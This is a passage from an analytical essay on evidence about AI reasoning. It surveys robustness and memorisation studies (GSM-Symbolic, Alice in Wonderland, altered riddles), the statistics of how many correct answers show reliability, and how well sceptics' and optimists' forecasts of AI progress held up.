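
The terms of the bet decided only who would pay, and they gave Caplan almost six more years to hold out, but he changed his mind after a single exam. He was probably convinced because he had written the questions, marked both sets of answers and then repeated the test with new material. An enthusiast's screenshots had not persuaded him, and he had suspected enthusiasts of picking out the best answers. He also had less to defend than most critics, since his doubts came from the history of technology rather than a theory of how neural networks work. And he was used to the idea of losing a bet, having written in 2020 that he almost surely would one day.

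Hofstadter conceded more than Caplan or Vitor, even though he had a theory to defend and had made no bet. That makes it hard to argue that people admit mistakes about AI only when a bet forces them to. But his concession is harder to learn from than theirs, because he never said which result had changed his mind or what would change it back, whereas anyone can test a new model on Caplan's midterms or Vitor's prompts.

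## Is success on the example enough? Tests of robustness and memorisation

Bryan Caplan suspected that his exam was in GPT-4's training data, so he gave the model a new one. The same check can test the most common reply to a model's success, that the model learned the published example and still lacks the ability. Gary Marcus made this reply in 2024, saying that his old questions were "presumably in the training set". If that explains the successes, models should do well on famous questions and badly on new ones of the same kind. Researchers have tested this with thousands of altered questions, and the results depend heavily on which model they used and what they changed.

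### Oliver's kiwis

The best-known of these tests is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with gaps for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, meaning that the models may have seen the original questions in training.

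They also added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65 per cent for the small Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt often didn't help.

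Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. They wrote that they would not expect a schoolchild who understood mathematics to show the variation they found in the models' results, but they didn't test any schoolchildren.

The finding about names and numbers has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they allowed for this, the effect disappeared in half of the remaining cases. They did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses.

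The finding about irrelevant clauses is better supported. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares clauses like the one about small kiwis with neutral filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. Filler containing the same number as the misleading clause lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the misleading clause lowered it by about 10. So the models were treating a stray number as something to calculate with, especially when the sentence around it suggested an operation, rather than simply struggling with longer questions.

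Newer models are robust to most of these changes. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The scores below give more weight to larger alterations.

| Change to the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Reworded | 87% | 92% | 97% |
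| Irrelevant sentences added | 68% | 95% | 97% |
| Conflicting instructions added | 69% | 74% | 87% |

Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o mini do much worse but had almost no effect on the other two models, which are more capable. These sentences may have been less misleading than the clause about the kiwis. Irrelevant details also made Gemini 2.5 Flash do much worse in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that adding two of them to school problems cut its accuracy by about 20 per cent. The test used only 60 problems, but the result is a reason to specify the language when calling a model robust.

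Results on harder problems are similar. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. For example, they spelled words backwards or alternated the words of two problems. They always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the scrambling, while the average accuracy of models with downloadable weights fell by up to 54 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, so it is unclear whether it could have solved those problems.

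### Alice's brother

Models can also fail a simple question that nobody has tried to make confusing. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl, Alice, has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They asked each model four versions of the question, each at least 30 times per type of prompt. GPT-4o was right 65 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 per cent. Most other models scored below 20 per cent.

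The results differed sharply between versions of the question. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. An enthusiast who published the first version and a critic who published the second would both have been reporting honestly, and each could have repeated the result many times.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they lacked a more basic skill. Most models did well when asked how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had, or how many girls there were in total. So they could add, and they knew that Alice was a girl. Yet adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised their scores on the original question. The paper's subtitle refers to "complete reasoning breakdown", but Nezhurina and colleagues did not conclude that the models never reasoned.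 When the strongest models answered correctly, the steps they wrote were mostly correct too.

Training models to reason has reduced this problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that reasoning models do much better on such questions, and that some with 32 billion parameters far outperform the largest ordinary models. But models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning still did well on some versions and badly on others.

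### Riddles without the trick

Famous riddles suit these tests because their answers are all over the web. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed.

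| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always answered as if there were a trick. Most people given the same wording gave the plain answer, even though "How is that possible?" suggests a trick.

This is strong evidence that a question's resemblance to a famous one can mislead recent models, but weaker evidence about what they can do at their best, because Fascendini and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for all the answers and asked for only a one-sentence explanation. Results also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent over both kinds of riddle and usually answered correctly when the trick had been removed.

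*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had predicted errors of this general kind from the way models learn. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with o1-preview. One pair of tasks was to form an acronym from the first letters of some words, which is common, and from the second letters, which is rare. Earlier models were much worse at some of the rare tasks, but o1-preview scored 100 per cent on the common acronyms and 99.9 per cent on the rare ones.

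A model that could only repeat familiar tasks would not have managed that, but familiarity still mattered. o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare acronyms, and when McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words beginning with *i*, it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at the usual order. Its accuracy in decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. Kambhampati's group found much the same with Blocksworld. Disguising the problems reduced the accuracy of reasoning models far less than that of earlier models, but still reduced it.

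### What models have memorised

Marcus is right that models memorise test questions. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. If a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the version without the trick.

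A model can also recognise a well-known problem when nobody has named it. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), models searched for the best value of an unidentified standard test function by choosing points and seeing the results. A model's distance from the best value tended to shrink by several orders of magnitude at about the time it identified the function. When the researchers disguised the functions by transforming the inputs and outputs, recognising one helped much less.

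Strong models can score highly without relying much on memory. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about real people and things with the same questions about invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67 per cent with the real names and 92.30 per cent with the invented ones, so memory cannot account for most of its success. The gap still matters, because the error rate was 1.78 times as high with the invented names (7.70 per cent, up from 4.33).

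*AssayBench* (2026), in which models predict the results of biological experiments, reports similarly mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro did better on highly cited experiments, as one would expect if its training data had included descriptions of them. But the leading models still outperformed other methods on the newest experiments.

### How many right answers are enough

Suppose a model gets each question wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The formula from LeCun's argument about accumulating errors then gives the chance that it answers *n* questions in a row correctly:

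(1 − e)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5 per cent for some value of *e*, a perfect run of *n* answers rules out that error rate with 95 per cent confidence.

| Right answers in a row | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One correct answer is therefore almost no evidence about reliability. GPT-4's fifteen correct answers to Marcus's old questions would have been consistent with an error rate of nearly one in five, even if the questions had been new and randomly chosen.

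The calculation fails if the questions are too much alike. Długosz and colleagues criticised the analysis of GSM-Symbolic partly for this reason, since a model that misunderstands one template will probably get many of its 50 versions wrong. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of versions per template and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. Take 300 questions made from six templates, with 50 versions of each. If ρ is 0.2 (an invented value), they are worth only about 28 independent questions, and a perfect score puts the error rate below about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

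The same arithmetic limits what a critic can conclude from a failure. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions, so a critic who asks that many will probably find one. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of altered competition problems on which leading models became less accurate. Chosen examples like these are useful for studying how models fail, but they cannot show how often it happens.

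In a long task, even a small error rate matters. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) estimates that Claude got 98.7 per cent of steps right in one kind of problem, but it completed 50 steps correctly only 55 per cent of the time.

### A claim about robustness that could fail

A claim such as Marcus's, that models have not "robustly solved" a kind of problem, becomes testable if its author specifies the questions, the pass mark and the system. For example, a critic could say: "Before 2028, no language model working without outside software will correctly answer 285 of 300 new written questions in English about household objects."

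The range of questions matters because ability in one format may not carry over to another. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that o3 was more accurate than people on a set of grid puzzles presented as text, but much worse when they were presented as images. Testers should draw questions from the whole range and keep them secret until the test. Ernest Davis pointed out that testers who use only questions an older model failed cannot detect any decline. Testing LeCun's concern about the long tail of unusual questions requires including some of them, since results on 300 ordinary questions don't show how a model handles unusual ones.

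The fairest pass mark is usually how well people do on the same questions. It would be unreasonable to insist that small changes never lower a model's score. In the riddle study, changing a few words moved people's accuracy by 30 points, and people got almost a fifth of the plain questions wrong with no time limit. A higher standard makes sense for some uses, such as calculating doses of medicine, but then the claim is about whether the model is good enough for the job, and people might not meet that standard either.

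The critic also has to name the system before the test, because the same model can behave very differently with extended reasoning switched on.

### Claims that have held

A collection of failed predictions cannot show how often critics are right, however many it contains. If critics made 1,000 claims about what models would not do and 950 of them held, the other 50 could still fill a book. Someone could also collect failed predictions of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what the site considers the loudest predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who doubted those forecasts were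 right, but the site chose its predictions for their loudness, so they don't show how often AI forecasts fail in general.

Models now usually reject nonsense questions like the ones Douglas Hofstadter put to GPT-3, but they still do badly with premises that are wrong in less obvious ways. An invented example is asking how many apples are left after someone eats nine out of six. When Golsefid asked arithmetic questions with impossible premises, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognised the problem only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and usually calculated an answer instead.

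Those were no longer the best models, but *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found a related weakness in a stronger one. GPT-5.6 completed 96.41 per cent of ordinary scientific tasks correctly, but its score fell by about 31 points when the researchers introduced an invalid premise. Marcus describes this kind of case, in which models learn to handle the published examples while the general weakness remains.

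Other claims were true for a while and then became false. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. Contests between ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems support him. In the scores below, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a negative number means the professionals did better.

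| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests. By summer 2026 it was too small to distinguish from luck, although people still took the top four places in the individual ranking. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who has been working with a company that makes an AI system of this kind, now thinks such systems are close to human performance. He says his earlier statement was probably true at the time, and the scores support this. He has also dropped his suspicion that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

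### Scoring sceptics and optimists together

It is fairer to compare sceptics and optimists on forecasts they made about the same questions before anyone knew the answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this in October for roughly the previous 18 months and included his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
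| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| When AI will solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
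| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. This fits with the AI Forecast Ledger's results, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure.

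Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. He also gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

There are two reasons not to read too much into these wrong forecasts. First, Todd points out that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. If it had slowed, the same forecasters would have looked wise. Second, many of them assumed that it would slow, so dozens of wrong forecasts may reflect one shared mistake, much as 50 versions of one template can reflect one misunderstanding.

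The result also depends on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent. The actual score was 40.7 per cent. These forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but their forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. They had expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later.

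Superforecasters are not generally worse than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions in a large 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Both did far better than the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

These forecasts are mostly about how soon something will happen, and a person can be badly wrong about the date without having said "never". Nobody seems to have scored claims of impossibility the same way, by recording every one when it was made and checking them all later.
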